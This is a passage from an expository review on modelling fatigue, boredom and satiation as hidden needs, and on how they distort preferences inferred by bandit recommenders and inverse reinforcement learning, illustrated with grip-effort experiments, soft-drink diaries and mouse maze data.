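With A = 12, S_E = 2 and S_R = 3, a person squeezes for 6 seconds, rests for 4, and repeats. A harder grip that raises S_E to 3 shortens each effort to 4 seconds but doesn't change the rests. Doubling all three numbers would change neither duration, so we can't infer the units of cost from the timing.

In the experiment, harder grips shortened efforts without changing rests. Higher pay lengthened efforts and shortened rests, so in the model it must both widen the bounds and speed up recovery. Inserm (2013), the French medical research institute, described part of this effect as a rise in the level of fatigue at which people take a break.

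Fitting the lengths of efforts and rests with adjustable rates and bounds is weak evidence. A better test is to change the variable and see what happens next, as in the earlier example of the neighbor who serves an early lunch. Meyniel and colleagues did this with three groups of 12 people. The first group had to squeeze for between 1 and 10 seconds, rest for 2 seconds, and then squeeze for as long as they liked. Longer first squeezes led to shorter second ones. For the second group, the first squeeze always lasted 7 seconds and the rest varied from 1 to about 12 seconds. Longer rests led to longer second squeezes, but the benefit leveled off, as expected once the cost has reached its lower bound. The third group chose how long to rest, and they rested longer after a longer squeeze.

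Other results make the variable look less like a simple bodily quantity. In a version with 15 people, the researchers displayed a difficulty level unrelated to the actual force required. The actual force determined how long people squeezed, but they rested longer when the display led them to expect hard work, even if the work turned out to be easy.

The variable also doesn't match what people say about their exhaustion. When 18 people rated their exhaustion after set efforts, an extra second raised the rating by about the same amount whether the grip was easy or hard, whereas in decisions to stop, an extra second counted for more when the grip was hard. The comparison is imperfect because it involves different people and different ranges of force. But *Cognitive task avoidance correlates with fatigue-induced performance decrement*, a study of mental work with 60 people, likewise found that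 avoiding a task correlated with a decline in performance and not with feeling tired. Asking people how tired they are may therefore not measure what leads them to stop or avoid a task.

Harder work also does not always mean less fatigue. *Vagus nerve stimulation boosts the drive to work for rewards* reports that stimulating the vagus nerve through the ear increased people's drive to work but did not change how cost evidence built up and declined.

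### A cycle of work and rest from one reward

*Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) connected fatigue more directly to reward. In the main task, 36 people made 216 choices between resting for five seconds for 1 credit and gripping for five seconds for 6, 8 or 10 credits. The same people had accepted at least 95% of these gripping offers in an earlier task, where they had to carry out only a random tenth of their choices. In the main task, they accepted fewer as their past effort added up, and became especially reluctant to accept the harder ones.

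The model that fitted best contains two kinds of fatigue. Recoverable fatigue, RF, rises with effort and falls with rest. Unrecoverable fatigue, UF, rises with effort and does not fall during the session. The value of an offer with reward R and effort E is

value = R − (RF + UF) × k × E²

where k measures how much the person dislikes effort when fresh. After work, RF rises by α × E and UF by θ × E. After a rest, RF falls by δ times the length of the rest, but never below its starting value. This model explained choices better than models with only one kind of fatigue or none.

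A formula like this can produce a cycle. Suppose a man is carrying boxes upstairs. Each box has a reward of 6 and k × E² is 2, so carrying a box is worth 6 − 2 × fatigue. A rest is worth 1. His fatigue starts at 1, rises by 0.6 with each box and falls by 0.6 with each rest. If he always takes the more valuable option, he carries three boxes and then alternates between one rest and one box, like the animal that dithers between two equal needs.

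Now suppose that switching between the two activities carries a penalty of 1, because he has to sit down or get going again. The table shows a full cycle, starting just after he has rested.

| Step | Fatigue | Value of carrying | Value of resting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 | 1 | carry |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1 − 1 = 0 | carry |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 | carry |
| 4 | 3.4 | −0.8 | 0 | rest |
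| 5 | 2.8 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 1 | rest |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 | 1 | rest |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 | 1 | carry |

He carries three boxes, rests three times and starts again. The penalty creates bouts under a single reward formula, as it did for the goat. It also creates two bounds like Meyniel's, since the man works until his fatigue passes 3 and rests until it drops below 2.

Unrecoverable fatigue ends the cycle. If each box also adds 0.15 of fatigue that rest can't remove, and he starts the day with a fatigue of 1, he carries three boxes, rests three times, carries three more, rests three times, carries two and stops for good.

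The evidence is stronger for recoverable fatigue than for unrecoverable fatigue. People in the choice experiment who had worked more had also earned more, so they may have wanted further credits less. To check this, Müller and colleagues had another 40 people grip or rest on command and rate their tiredness each time. The ratings rose after effort and fell after rest, the size of the reward did not affect them, and the model with both kinds of fatigue again fitted best. These results support the recoverable part well. The unrecoverable part only increases, as elapsed time does, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out boredom or time on task as its cause.

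Agrawal and colleagues think mental fatigue instead reflects the value of pausing to replay past experience, which improves later decisions. Their simulated agent learns to find a reward in a grid. It doesn't pause to replay at first because it knows too little, then pauses often, and stops pausing once it has mastered the task. This implies that a hard task should become less tiring with mastery, whereas it should stay tiring if fatigue comes from depletion. They apply the idea to a six-hour experiment in which people who did hard memory and switching tasks became more impulsive in choices about money, while people who did easy tasks did not. But both groups performed steadily throughout, so it isn't clear what the people with hard tasks still had to learn.

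### What boredom might be tracking

A clerk who sorts letters all day gradually gets bored. In the account closest to hunger, she has an internal level of interest that falls while she sorts and recovers while she does something else. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, propose a more flexible version, in which people try to keep their mental engagement within a range and boredom is one sign that they have left it. The range has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Trudel and colleagues cite an air-traffic-control task that people found most boring when it was very easy or very hard. They present homeostasis as an analogy and do not claim that thinking uses up a supply of anything.

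A second account treats boredom as a signal of opportunity cost, the value of what the clerk gives up by continuing to sort. Agrawal and colleagues focus on the value of finding out about alternatives. In their example, one option is always worth 1, and another starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step with equal probability. The agent sees the second option's value only by trying it, which yields 1 less on average than choosing the first. After two steps, the second option has a one-in-four chance of being worth 2, so the average benefit of having checked is 0.25 for each later choice, and checking is worthwhile only if more than four choices remain. After eight steps, the average benefit is about 0.73, and two remaining choices are enough. The benefit grows because the agent has become less certain about the second option's value, even though its average is still 0.

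This resembles a need, because the urge to look elsewhere grows over time and looking elsewhere relieves it. However, the change is in the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, not in a level that its activity has depleted.

According to the third account, boredom signals that learning has slowed. Agrawal and colleagues describe an experiment by Geana and colleagues in which people predicted a series of numbers. In one condition the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn, in another they were completely random, and in a third people saw each number in advance. People were less bored when their prediction errors were changing more, which suggests that they were still learning. In a second experiment, people could switch between these tasks. They spent the most time on the learnable one, although they would have earned more on the one that showed them the numbers in advance.

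The accounts agree that the clerk will get bored if nothing else changes. They disagree about what happens when something does.

| What changes | Falling level of interest | Opportunity cost | Slower learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears about a more interesting job | no change | more bored at once | no change |
| She returns to sorting after a week away | less bored | depends on her other options | as bored as before, unless she has forgotten how |
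| The office adopts a new sorting system | no change | less bored, if it is worth learning | less bored |

Geana and colleagues tested something close to the first row. People played a game of choosing between two options, knowing that another task would follow. Those who expected a more interesting task found the game more boring, and people who were more bored experimented more within it. Nothing about their recent activity explains the difference in boredom, so this favors opportunity cost over the simple versions of the other two. The result is puzzling, though, because people could not leave the game early, so playing it took no time away from the next task. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that boredom may track the value of alternatives even when they are out of reach. The effect is weaker in other experiments, where a more enjoyable alternative changes how boring people say a task is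 but not how quickly or accurately they do it.

The accounts can also be combined. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a task's value includes what a person can still learn from it, so the alternatives look better as learning slows. An observer would then need to know how long the clerk has been sorting, what she has learned, and what she has heard about other jobs.

Boredom differs from hunger most clearly in that no particular act satisfies it the way food satisfies hunger. Trudel and colleagues point out that bored people want to be engaged in something but don't want to do anything available. *On the Function of Boredom* argues that boredom encourages people to seek new experiences, even possibly unpleasant ones. Doing nothing, which helps with fatigue, may make boredom worse. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right*, note that people usually, but perhaps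 not always, avoid mental effort, and examine how context affects their aversion to effort and to boredom.

### Can a modeler invent a need for anything?

Suppose the woman with the sandwich goes out on her balcony for ten minutes. A modeler could say that she has a need for balconies, which grew while she was indoors and shrank while she was outside. Nobody could use her log to refute this if the only evidence for the need is the behavior it is meant to explain. As with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, a modeler could explain any change in behavior this way. Boredom is an especially convenient need to propose, because switching to another activity is both the sign that people are bored and the way they stop being bored.

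To answer this objection, the modeler has to say how the need rises and falls, and use that to predict something other than the switch that suggested the need. If the need for balconies is real and works like hunger, keeping the woman indoors longer should make her next visit longer, and an extra morning visit should delay the afternoon one. A modeler who can reset the need before every visit could fit any timing of twenty visits, but would need twenty adjustments. By contrast, Meyniel's model uses the same few numbers for every squeeze and rest at a given pay and difficulty.

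Short-term fatigue passes this test, because people's later behavior changed as predicted when researchers imposed effort or rest. The evidence for slower fatigue is weaker, because nobody in these experiments waited to see whether people recovered from it. Repeating Müller and colleagues' task after a nap or a night's sleep would help test this. Researchers who simulate agents avoid this difficulty, because they write the hidden variable, such as a frustration counter, into the agent themselves.

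The objection applies more strongly to the set-point account of boredom. Trudel and colleagues let the set point vary with context and experience, and suggest that people who are often bored may have an unrealistic one. If frequent boredom is the only sign of an unrealistic set point, the set point doesn't explain the boredom. They propose looking for independent signs in task errors, heart rate or pupil size, but no one yet knows which of these would work. Existing physiological studies are split almost evenly on whether boredom involves high or low arousal.

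A deprivation experiment would be more direct. Researchers could keep people on a dull task for ten, twenty or forty minutes, then let them choose freely from the same set of activities. If people need engagement the way they need food, they should seek more stimulation after a longer dull spell and then return to their usual level. If boredom reflects only the options on offer, telling people about a better option should matter more than an extra half hour on the dull task.

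## How does satiation distort what choices reveal about preferences?

A man chooses between two lunches every day. Lunch A is a noodle soup and lunch B is a curry. When he hasn't had either for a while, A is worth 10 to him and B is worth 8. Each lunch has a satiation level, which starts at zero and changes once a day:

new satiation = ½ × (old satiation + 1 if he has just eaten that lunch)

value today = fresh value − 8 × satiation

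He always takes the lunch that is worth more to him that day.

| Day | Satiation with A | Satiation with B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.625 | 7.5 | 3 | A |
| 6 | 0.656 | 0.313 | 4.75 | 5.5 | B |

Suppose a man alternates indefinitely between two lunches, though he prefers lunch A when he hasn't eaten either recently. If a learner infers a fixed value for each lunch from how often he chooses it, both get a reward of log(1/2), because he chooses each half the time. These values imply that he is indifferent. When he comes home after a month abroad, he would prefer A, but an assistant using the learned values would have no basis for choosing it over the other lunch.

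His choices also reveal little about how much he prefers A. He would make the same choices whether a fresh A were worth 8.1 or 10.6, because he keeps alternating as long as A's advantage is below 8/3, or about 2.7. If A were worth 11.5, he would settle into repeating A, A, B, and the learner would infer a clear preference for A.

### Satiation models in marketing and economics

The man's rule is a version of the goat's squared drive. Treat each satiation level as a stock with a set point, 1.75 for A and 1.5 for B, and let the drive be 4 times the sum of the squared deficits. Eating A adds 1 to its stock s, so the drive falls by

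4 × [(1.75 − s)² − (0.75 − s)²] = 10 − 8s

which is the value of A. The same calculation for B gives 8 − 8s. The overnight halving plays the part of depletion.

McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, built a similar model to explain why people switch between soft drinks. It keeps a stock of each attribute, such as sweetness or caffeine, and not of each drink. Every drink adds to the stocks, and they shrink by half each day. A person's preference for a drink is

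−Σ wⱼ × (Iⱼ + Xⱼ − Lⱼ)²

where Iⱼ is the current stock of attribute j, Xⱼ is the amount in the drink, Lⱼ is the person's ideal level and wⱼ is the attribute's importance. The best drink is the one that brings the stocks closest to their ideal levels. Because similar drinks share attributes, someone who has had Pepsi all week may turn down a Coke. A learner that tracked only Coke would see no recent Cokes and might conclude that the person had stopped liking it.

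McAlister tested the model on 36 business students who kept soft-drink diaries for 81 days in 1978. Twice a week, they also ranked ten drinks by how much they wanted each one at that moment. McAlister fitted the model to the first 50 days and compared it with two versions of a model with fixed preferences. The satiation model matched the students' rankings better, unsurprisingly, because a fixed model gives the same ranking every time. It also predicted more of the drinks they chose in the last 30 days. This is stronger evidence, especially since McAlister had no data on daily retention and set it to one half for every student and attribute.

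However, predictive accuracy is an uncertain test of satiation, because a model of random choice can predict purchases better than a satiation model even when satiation causes all the switching. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* used simulated purchases by consumers who followed McAlister's model exactly. Simple models of random choice still predicted the purchases better than McAlister's model did, partly because they were easier to estimate.

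Economists usually assume that each serving has the same value however recently the person had the last one, apart from discounting. Baucells and Sarin dropped this assumption in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, restate the model. If a person has satiation level y and consumes an amount x, then

utility = v(y + x) − v(y)

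next satiation level = ρ × (y + x)

where v is a curve that flattens as consumption grows and ρ is the share of satiation that remains in the next period. Suppose v is the square root, and someone eats a slice of cake worth 1. A second slice straight afterward is worth √2 − 1, or 0.41, exactly what it would add to a double portion. After a gap that removes half the satiation, it is worth 0.52. After a very long gap it is worth 1, as in the standard model. With servings of one unit and a quadratic v, the formula gives the man's linear rule.

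### Rebounding bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. In the classic version, each option has a fixed average reward. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, instead let each option lose value with use and recover with rest:

next satiation = ρ × (satiation + 1 if chosen) + noise

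reward = b − λ × satiation

Here b is the option's value without satiation, and λ is how strongly satiation lowers it. In the example of the man's lunches, ρ = ½, λ = 8 and there is no noise.

Liu and colleagues proved that always taking the best immediate option is optimal if there is no noise and all the options have the same b, ρ and λ. This greedy policy then cycles through the options. Someone with ten equally good songs would play them in rotation and seem to value variety for its own sake, even though they always choose the song they would enjoy most at that moment.

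The theorem doesn't cover A and B, because their fresh values differ. Alternating is still the best plan for six days, with a total value of 45. But if a fresh A were worth 14 and only three days remained, the greedy choices would be A, A again, and then either lunch, for a total of 14 + 10 + 8 = 32. Eating B on the second day would give 14 + 8 + 12 = 34, because A would partly recover by the third day.

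Planning like this can mislead even an observer who knows the satiation rule. On the second day, the man turns down an A worth 10 for a B worth 8. An observer who assumed he always takes the best immediate option would conclude that A's fresh value exceeds B's by at most 4, when it actually exceeds it by 6.

Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan for a learner that doesn't know the satiation rule. It first picks each option many times in a row. If the man eats A on four consecutive days, its values are 10, 6, 4 and 3, so the total drops from the first value are 0, 4, 6 and 7. Each total is half the previous one, plus 4. The algorithm fits a straight line to pairs of successive totals. The slope gives ρ = ½ and the intercept gives ρλ = 4, so λ = 8. The first value gives b = 10. The algorithm then uses these estimates to plan the next w steps, carries out the plan,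 and plans again.

Regret is the reward that a learner loses by not following the best plan. With K options and T steps, Liu and colleagues showed that the algorithm's regret grows no faster than

K^½ × T^⅔ × log T

provided T is large enough and w is at most T^⅔. Leaving the logarithm aside, eight times as many steps mean at most about four times as much regret, so the bound on the average loss per step halves. The comparison restarts every w steps from whatever satiation the learner has already caused. It therefore leaves out losses in one stretch that come from tiring the person in an earlier one.

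The algorithm also depends on the person starting unsated. If the man had eaten A the day before the trial, its values would be 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. The drops from the first value would be 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, which fit a straight line perfectly but give b = 6 and λ = 4, so the learner would rank B above A. The method also needs a numerical reward at every step, while a learner that watches choices sees only which option the person picked. The exploration could also be tedious for a real person, because with five options and 400 steps, the algorithm would serve each option about eleven times in a row before using what it had learned.

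### Evidence from people

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's preferences stay fixed during a short session. Online workers read comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Some readers were randomly assigned to one of two orders, which contained the same number of comics from each series. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the orders (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). The session took less than half an hour, so fixed preferences are a poor assumption even over short periods. The difference alone doesn't show that satiation caused it, because repetition can also make people like something more.

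Laboratory studies have measured the decline more directly. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects several of them. On a 100-point scale, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute of listening. Enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

Listening records show that people return to songs they have dropped. Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, studied 687 users of the music service Last.fm and the songs they played repeatedly. The model gives each song two hidden states for each user: "sensitization", in which the user plays it again soon, and "boredom", in which the gaps are long. The estimated chance of leaving either state rose the longer the song had been in it, as expected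 if interest wears out and then recovers. A version of the model with a constant chance of leaving each state predicted the gaps less well. In the mice with two spouts, by contrast, the chance of switching stayed about the same however long a bout had lasted.

Kapoor also used the model to recommend familiar songs. On average, 16.4% of its ten suggestions were songs the user played in that session, compared with 13.3% for the best alternative, which favored recently played songs. For songs the model classed as boring or recovering, the figures were 5.1% and 2.2%. This advantage is evidence that people come back to things they have tired of, but nobody asked the users whether they were bored. A long gap between plays of a song could also mean that a favorite band had released a new album.

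*CIRS* (2022) reports a similar pattern among 7,176 users of a video platform. They watched a smaller share of a video, and spent less time in its comments, when they had seen more videos with the same tag in the past hour or when less time had passed since the last one. However, the data came from ordinary viewing, and a platform that shows many videos on one topic may run out of good ones, which would produce the same decline without satiation.

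*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) describes a more recent trial with ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to older people. A bandit algorithm chose suggestions for 34 users and could not repeat an activity too soon or too often. The users accepted 61% of suggestions after two weeks and 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% under ElliQ's existing rules. The trial doesn't show how much the limits on repetition helped, because the existing rules already included such limits and no group went without them.

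Zvi and Kaminka then used a simulation to test an algorithm that learns each person's limits. Their simulated user always rejects an activity that comes back too soon, and otherwise accepts it with a fixed probability. An algorithm that ignores the limit averages over both cases. If someone accepts drawing 90% of the time when it is well spaced, but half the offers come too soon, the observed acceptance rate is 45%.

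The new algorithm first searches for the shortest acceptable gap, then estimates the probability. In a test on one simulated user with the company's actual spacing limits, its probability estimates were off by an average of 0.025, compared with 0.149 for a standard algorithm. This comparison measures the distortion directly, but only in a simulation where the limit is sharp, as the algorithm assumes. Learning was also slow. In the main simulations, the faster version needed an average of 562 sessions to learn the spacing limits, or more than nine months at two sessions a day.

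### Variety seeking and real changes of taste

People switch for many reasons besides satiation. In McAlister's example, a diary shows someone drinking Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr. Pepper on Wednesday because it was cheap, 7-Up on Thursday for a change of pace, Pepsi on Friday because the shop had no Coke, and club soda on Saturday to mix with Scotch. In earlier studies that controlled for price and availability, people first explored unfamiliar products systematically and later alternated among a few favorites. Early switching may therefore come from a wish for information rather than from satiation.

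Someone who switches from cola to another drink may be temporarily tired of cola or may enjoy change in itself. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* puts several accounts of this kind into one framework so that researchers can test them against each other. A few weeks without either drink helps separate the two explanations, because someone who was tired of cola should want it again, while someone who likes to differ from last time should still choose the other drink. Similar products also help, because switching from Coke to Pepsi provides change but little relief from caffeine or sweetness.

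Repeated exposure can also change a person's tastes. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the shape of an invented product 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale for each additional time they saw it. *Ex2Vec* (2023), which models repeated listening on a music streaming service, assumes that liking rises with exposure, peaks and then declines as the listener becomes satiated. A listener who is still approaching the peak and one who has passed it may rate a song equally today, but another ten plays would move their ratings in opposite directions.

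Assumptions about how past choices affect preferences matter when designing a recommender. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, obtain some of their guarantees by assuming that people generally come to prefer what they have chosen before. Under satiation, what people have chosen recently becomes less appealing to them. Constant novelty isn't a safe alternative, since *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) proposes that each person has a limit beyond which more unfamiliar material brings no further benefit.

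Simulations by Curmei and colleagues show that a decline followed by a recovery can have a cause other than satiation. In one of their models, people come to like content that is better than they expected and to dislike content that is worse. A recommender that keeps showing a favorite raises expectations until the favorite disappoints, and the person's liking collapses. Expectations then fall, and the cycle can start again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they did not test the model on real users.

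Baucells and Sarin distinguish satiation from habituation, in which past consumption raises the level a person regards as normal. Both make the next serving less enjoyable, but if the value function v flattens as consumption grows, satiation lowers the value of an extra unit, and so the desire for more, while habituation raises both. Someone used to good restaurants may get little pleasure from an ordinary one and still pay a lot for a better meal. Enjoyment ratings alone therefore cannot separate the two effects, but researchers can do so by also asking what people would pay for more.

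### "Now" and "in general"

If an interviewer asks the man which lunch he prefers now, his answer will change from day to day. McAlister showed that if a researcher fits such answers with a model that ignores recent consumption, the estimated importance weights are correct, but each estimated set point is too low by exactly the current satiation level. For lunch A, with a set point of 1.75 and a satiation level of 0.5, the researcher would infer a set point of 1.25.

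Asking people about their preferences in general gives steadier answers. In McAlister's analysis, these answers are off by the average stock, which doesn't change from day to day. But they may not match what a person wants on any particular day. Someone who alternates between very sweet and unsweetened drinks could seem to want a moderately sweet one, which they never choose.

General answers can also understate a strong preference. Suppose the man reports each lunch's average value over the past few months. Under his satiation rule, a lunch's long-run average satiation equals the share of days he eats it. While he alternates, both averages are one half, so he reports 6 for A and 4 for B, which matches the true difference of 2. If a fresh A is worth 11.5, he eats it two days out of three and tires of it more. He then reports 6.2 for A and 5.3 for B, a difference of less than 1, although the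 fresh lunches differ by 3.5.

People asked which lunch they prefer "in general" may not average over situations. Some may imagine having eaten neither lunch recently, and others may answer from how they feel at the time, as people do when they misjudge their future hunger. Baucells and Sarin call this projection bias. A clearer question would state the situation, as in "If you had eaten neither for a month, which would you choose?"

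### Better ways to ask

Spacing out the questions lets satiation fade. If the man was fresh when he ate A, it is worth 6 to him the next day, 8 the day after and 9 on the third day, when he will rank it above a fresh B. The right interval depends on how fast he recovers. If he kept 90% of his satiation from one day to the next and A lost 8 points on the first day, the wait would be two weeks. Spacing fails if he eats soup between questions. It also works less well for needs that keep growing, because a person who has gone a long time without food isn't in a neutral state.

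Randomizing the order of questions prevents one option from always coming last, when people are most satiated. But it equalizes satiation across options only if people tire of them equally fast. Suppose the man compares A with a salad worth 9.5 when fresh, whose value falls by only 2 times his satiation with it. He tastes each twice, in random order, and his satiation halves between tastings as it does between days. His ratings would average about 8.6 for A and 9.1 for the salad, though he prefers A when both are fresh. Comparing only his first taste of each would give the right ranking. Random order still helps detect the problem, as in the comics experiment, because any systematic effect of position shows that the answers depend on what came before.

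A learner with a record of recent consumption can estimate satiation and correct for it, and McAlister's diaries suggest that even a rough correction helps. The record has to include everything that contributes to satiation, since cake adds to the stock of sweetness as much as a soft drink does. Shopping receipts may not be enough, because a household may be stockpiling what it buys. Even with a complete record, some choices reveal little about preferences. A learner that knew the man's satiation rule exactly could conclude from months of alternation only that the fresh values of A and B differ by less than 2.7.

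Asking about whole sequences can narrow that range. While the man is fresh, the interviewer could offer him a choice between A, B, A and B, A, B for the next three days. Their totals are 26 and 24, so he should choose the first. Both plans repeat one lunch after the same gap, so satiation lowers both totals by the same amount, and the difference comes from A's higher fresh value. The interviewer could then test for satiation by offering him A, B, A or A, A, B, which both contain two As and one B. The second totals only 24 because he eats A on consecutive days.

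These answers depend on how well he predicts what he will enjoy. Baucells and Sarin show that people who decide about each period separately can end up with much less enjoyment than those who consider the periods together. A man who thinks about each day separately, for example, might choose his favorite lunch for every day of the plan. The interviewer could check his predictions by having him follow some of the plans and rate each meal as he eats it.

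## What do reward-learning methods infer when the internal state is hidden?

When the trough was beside the hay, the goat ate, drank, ate, drank, ate and stopped, because each mouthful changed what it needed most. Suppose a learner sees only these actions. The usual model gives eating and drinking one fixed reward each and makes the choice between them partly random. To fit the three bites and two sips, the learner gives eating a 60% chance every time, which makes the reward for a bite about 0.4 higher than for a sip (log(0.6/0.4)), and it treats everything else in the sequence as noise.

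This learner can't predict the order of the goat's choices. It assigns the actual sequence a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4², or 3.5%, the same as three bites followed by two sips. It gives the goat a 52% chance of repeating its last choice, but the goat never did. It also can't predict when the goat stops. After the last bite, it gives another bite a probability of 60%, though that bite would be worth −4 to the goat.

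Even the 60% results from the goat's starting needs, not its tastes, because the goat's reward treats food and water identically. If the goat had started with hunger 5 and thirst 6, it would have taken three sips and two bites, and the learner would have inferred a preference for water.

A switching-reward model does better. It counts stopping as a third action and has hidden modes for food, water and rest, with the probability of each next mode depending only on the current one. The goat went from food to water twice and from food to rest once, so the learner estimates those probabilities as 2/3 and 1/3. The goat always went from water back to food. The table shows the probability each model assigns to the goat's next action. The last column is for a learner that is given the goat's true reward and starting needs.

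| Action | One fixed reward | Hidden modes | Reward over hunger and thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| drink | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| eat | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| drink | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| eat | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| stop | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| whole trace | 0.2% | 15% | 100% |

A researcher who compared only the first two models would find strong support for hidden modes, even though the goat's reward never switches. The comparison shows that the first model is missing something but doesn't identify what. The hidden-mode model also has the weakness of making the goat as likely to stop after the first bite, when it is still very hungry, as after the third.

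### A maze with two hidden variables

Researchers have made a similar comparison with real animals. In 2021 Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published records of mice running through a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends), and a mouse passes six forks between the entrance and any dead end. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink from a port at one dead end. Ten others were not short of water and had no port.

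The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A record of the mouse's position therefore leaves out both its thirst, which is internal, and whether the port is ready, which is external. Both affect what the mouse should do, and a drink changes both at the same moment. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* that the 90-second rule forces a mouse to leave the port after drinking. A mouse that leaves may be less thirsty, or it may be just as thirsty but have learned that the port won't give more water for a while. An observer would see the same turn toward home in both cases.

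### What makes the goal change?

Four methods of inverse reinforcement learning allow the mouse's reward to change as it runs. They differ mainly in what determines the change.

Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), makes the reward depend on time. It learns a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every node, and a weight for each map at each second. The reward at node s and second t is

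r_t(s) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

where the u's are the maps and the α's are the weights. The method favors weights that change little from one second to the next, on the grounds that thirst, hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with single decisions.

All trips share the same weights, so the reward function ten seconds into one trip is the same as ten seconds into any other. This makes sense only if the trips are alike, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out 200 similar trips by the water-restricted mice. They recovered one map with high reward at the water port and another with high reward at the entrance, which was the mouse's way home. The water weight started high and fell, the home weight rose, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. They interpret this as the effect of satiation and fatigue.

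Six seconds is a short time for a mouse to become tired. The port is six forks from the entrance, so a mouse passing about one node per second would only just have arrived. The weights may instead reflect the point in a typical trip when the mouse has drunk and the port has closed. The method can't separate these explanations, because the weights don't change in response to what a mouse does. If a mouse took a wrong turn and reached the port late, the model would still raise the reward for going home, even though the mouse had not yet drunk.

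Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, makes the change a matter of chance. It is a switching-reward model in which the mouse may change mode at every step, with a probability that depends only on the mode it is in. The learner has to find the rewards, the probabilities and the modes together, so it starts with a guess and then repeats two steps:

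1. It works out how likely a mouse in each mode would be to make each recorded move. It combines this with the switching probabilities to estimate which mode the mouse was in at every moment.
2. It uses those estimates to update the switching probabilities, and fits each mode's reward to the moves that probably belong to that mode.

The researchers applied this to the same 200 trips. A criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored two modes. In the mode they called "thirsty", the mouse runs straight to the port, and in the mode they called "tired", it runs back to the entrance and stays there. For 207 trips by the mice with free access to water, they again chose two modes, "exploring" and "tired".

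Nobody measured the mice's thirst or tiredness. The names "thirsty" and "tired" are interpretations of where each mode leads, so a mouse that went home because the port had closed would count as "tired" even if it was rested. The model also treats a switch from thirsty to tired as equally likely just before and just after a drink. It can detect the switch once the mouse has turned around, but it can't use the drink to predict the turn.

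The paper concludes that the mice's goals change in steps rather than smoothly, because its method predicted their moves better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. But in a simulation, its method predicted better even when both methods had only one reward, so some of its advantage comes from how it fits a reward to moves rather than from modeling goals as changing in steps. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) has since argued for smooth change, on the grounds that behavior evolves continuously and discrete segments impose artificial boundaries on it.

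Neither answer would show whether a need causes the behavior. The goat's hunger and thirst fell by the same small amount with each mouthful, yet its action changed abruptly whenever one need became greater than the other.

### Adding place and memory

Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, keeps the hidden modes but adds two kinds of dependence on the past. The first makes the chance of switching depend on the mouse's location. They reason that a mouse near the port has probably just drunk and will look for something else, while one far from it has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. Location is therefore a rough proxy for thirst, but sometimes a bad one, since a mouse two nodes from the port may be on its way to its first drink in an hour.

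The second addition augments the state within each mode, so the mode's reward depends on the last few places as well as the present one. With a memory of two places, the reward at the port can depend on whether the mouse was already there.

Ke and colleagues cut the records of the ten water-restricted mice into 238 sequences of 500 steps, without needing to select similar trips. They found three modes, which they called water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere and 0.4 for staying. This fits the 90-second rule, so even a very short memory seems to capture something about the port's timer.

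Lengthening the memory to three or four places further improved predictions of sequences the learner had not seen, and four was the best length Ke and colleagues tried. They suggest that mice rely on their history because they don't know the whole maze. But a longer memory also holds more information about when the mouse last drank, which would improve predictions even for a mouse that knew the maze perfectly.

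A four-place memory is still too short to cover a mouse's return from the port to the entrance, which takes six moves. By the time the mouse arrives, only the hidden mode can carry information about the drink. A longer memory also takes longer to fit. Ke and colleagues report that a two-place memory took 15 to 30 minutes and a four-place memory two to three hours, though on different processors.

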